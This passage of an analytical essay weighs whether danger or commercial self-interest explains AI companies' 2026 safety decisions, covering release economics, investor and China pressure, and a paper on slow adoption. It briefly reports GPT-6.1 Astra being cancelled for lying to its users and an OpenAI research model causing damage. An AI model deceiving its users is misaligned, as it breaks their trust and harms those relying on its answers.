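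A company can decide to take a risk that is bad for everyone else. Suppose releasing a model a month early would earn $400 million, with a 1% chance of an accident that costs the company $5 billion and other people $95 billion. The company's expected loss is $50 million, so the early release looks profitable. The expected loss to everyone, including the company, is $1 billion, so the company should wait. Lawsuits would change the company's decision only if it expected to pay the victims more than $35 billion after an accident, a little over a third of their losses.

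Investors can add to this pressure because they expect a return on the billions they put in. The rise in Anthropic's share price on the day it announced the delay suggests that investors can tolerate a six-week delay, but it doesn't show how they would react to a year-long one.

Companies can argue that Chinese developers could overtake them during a long slowdown, and this argument also persuades governments. Berkowitz saw no sign of anyone in China having second thoughts about speed. But a short slowdown would be possible, and competition with China doesn't excuse a company for leaving its monitoring off.

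The White House mostly favors speed. Trump has called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China, and Sacks told CBS News that the fears were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). AI has also been a major driver of American economic growth, and Burke notes that Trump's deals with technology companies tie the economy more closely to their success. But a federal agency evaluates some companies' models, so the administration hasn't left safety entirely to the developers.

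Capability is also easier to advertise. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. The public will hear about the proof even if Anthropic never sells the model.

### How quickly people can use what AI can do

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), by the AI researchers Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, questions how much the latest capabilities matter by themselves. The researchers expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they argue that people and organizations will set the pace of its effects, because they have to change how they work before they can use it. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and on open-ended tasks.

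If they are right, safe operation could become more valuable to AI companies without any incident or lawsuit. A bank that doesn't trust its agent with payments gains little from a model that is better at mathematics, but it might pay a lot for one it can supervise and correct. Companies that sell to businesses should then invest in supervision first, and keep investing as their customers hand over more work. OpenAI's tools for supervising agents fit this prediction, though its DevDay keynote was mostly about autonomy.

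Their argument also leads to different policies from Amodei's. They call for reforming institutions and say societal resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, is the most neglected defense against AI's risks. Amodei wants to slow the development of frontier models. Governments could do both, and slower development would give institutions more time to adapt. But slow adoption doesn't protect against a model that causes damage before anyone has adopted it, as OpenAI's research model did in July. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they don't assume it will lead to superintelligence.

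### Where the explanations conflict

Danger and self-interest can both explain the same decision, and both probably explain why Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview. The two explanations predict different decisions only when caution would hurt the company, and in several of those cases the company chose the less cautious option. OpenAI's executives kept to their test schedule after two employees warned them, and Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause when it expected that keeping it would let rivals get ahead. Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, however, also served OpenAI's interests, because the company avoided selling a model that lied to its users.

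Danger seems to explain when the companies acted in 2026, and competition explains why they didn't do more. But lawsuits better explain the protections for teenagers, and state laws better explain some of the published frameworks. Reputation may explain why OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise on the same day.

The November delay is the hardest case to attribute to a single motive. Anthropic says no incident prompted it, and it came after the election and the share sale, so it fits Amodei's stated concern about danger better than a simple publicity campaign. But Anthropic's staff were frightened, more than 1,000 people had just signed a statement calling the company unsafe, and Amodei was about to ask Congress for a law. Any of these could have affected the decision. If a delay continued after a rival released a better model, it would be much harder to explain by anything except concern about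 danger.
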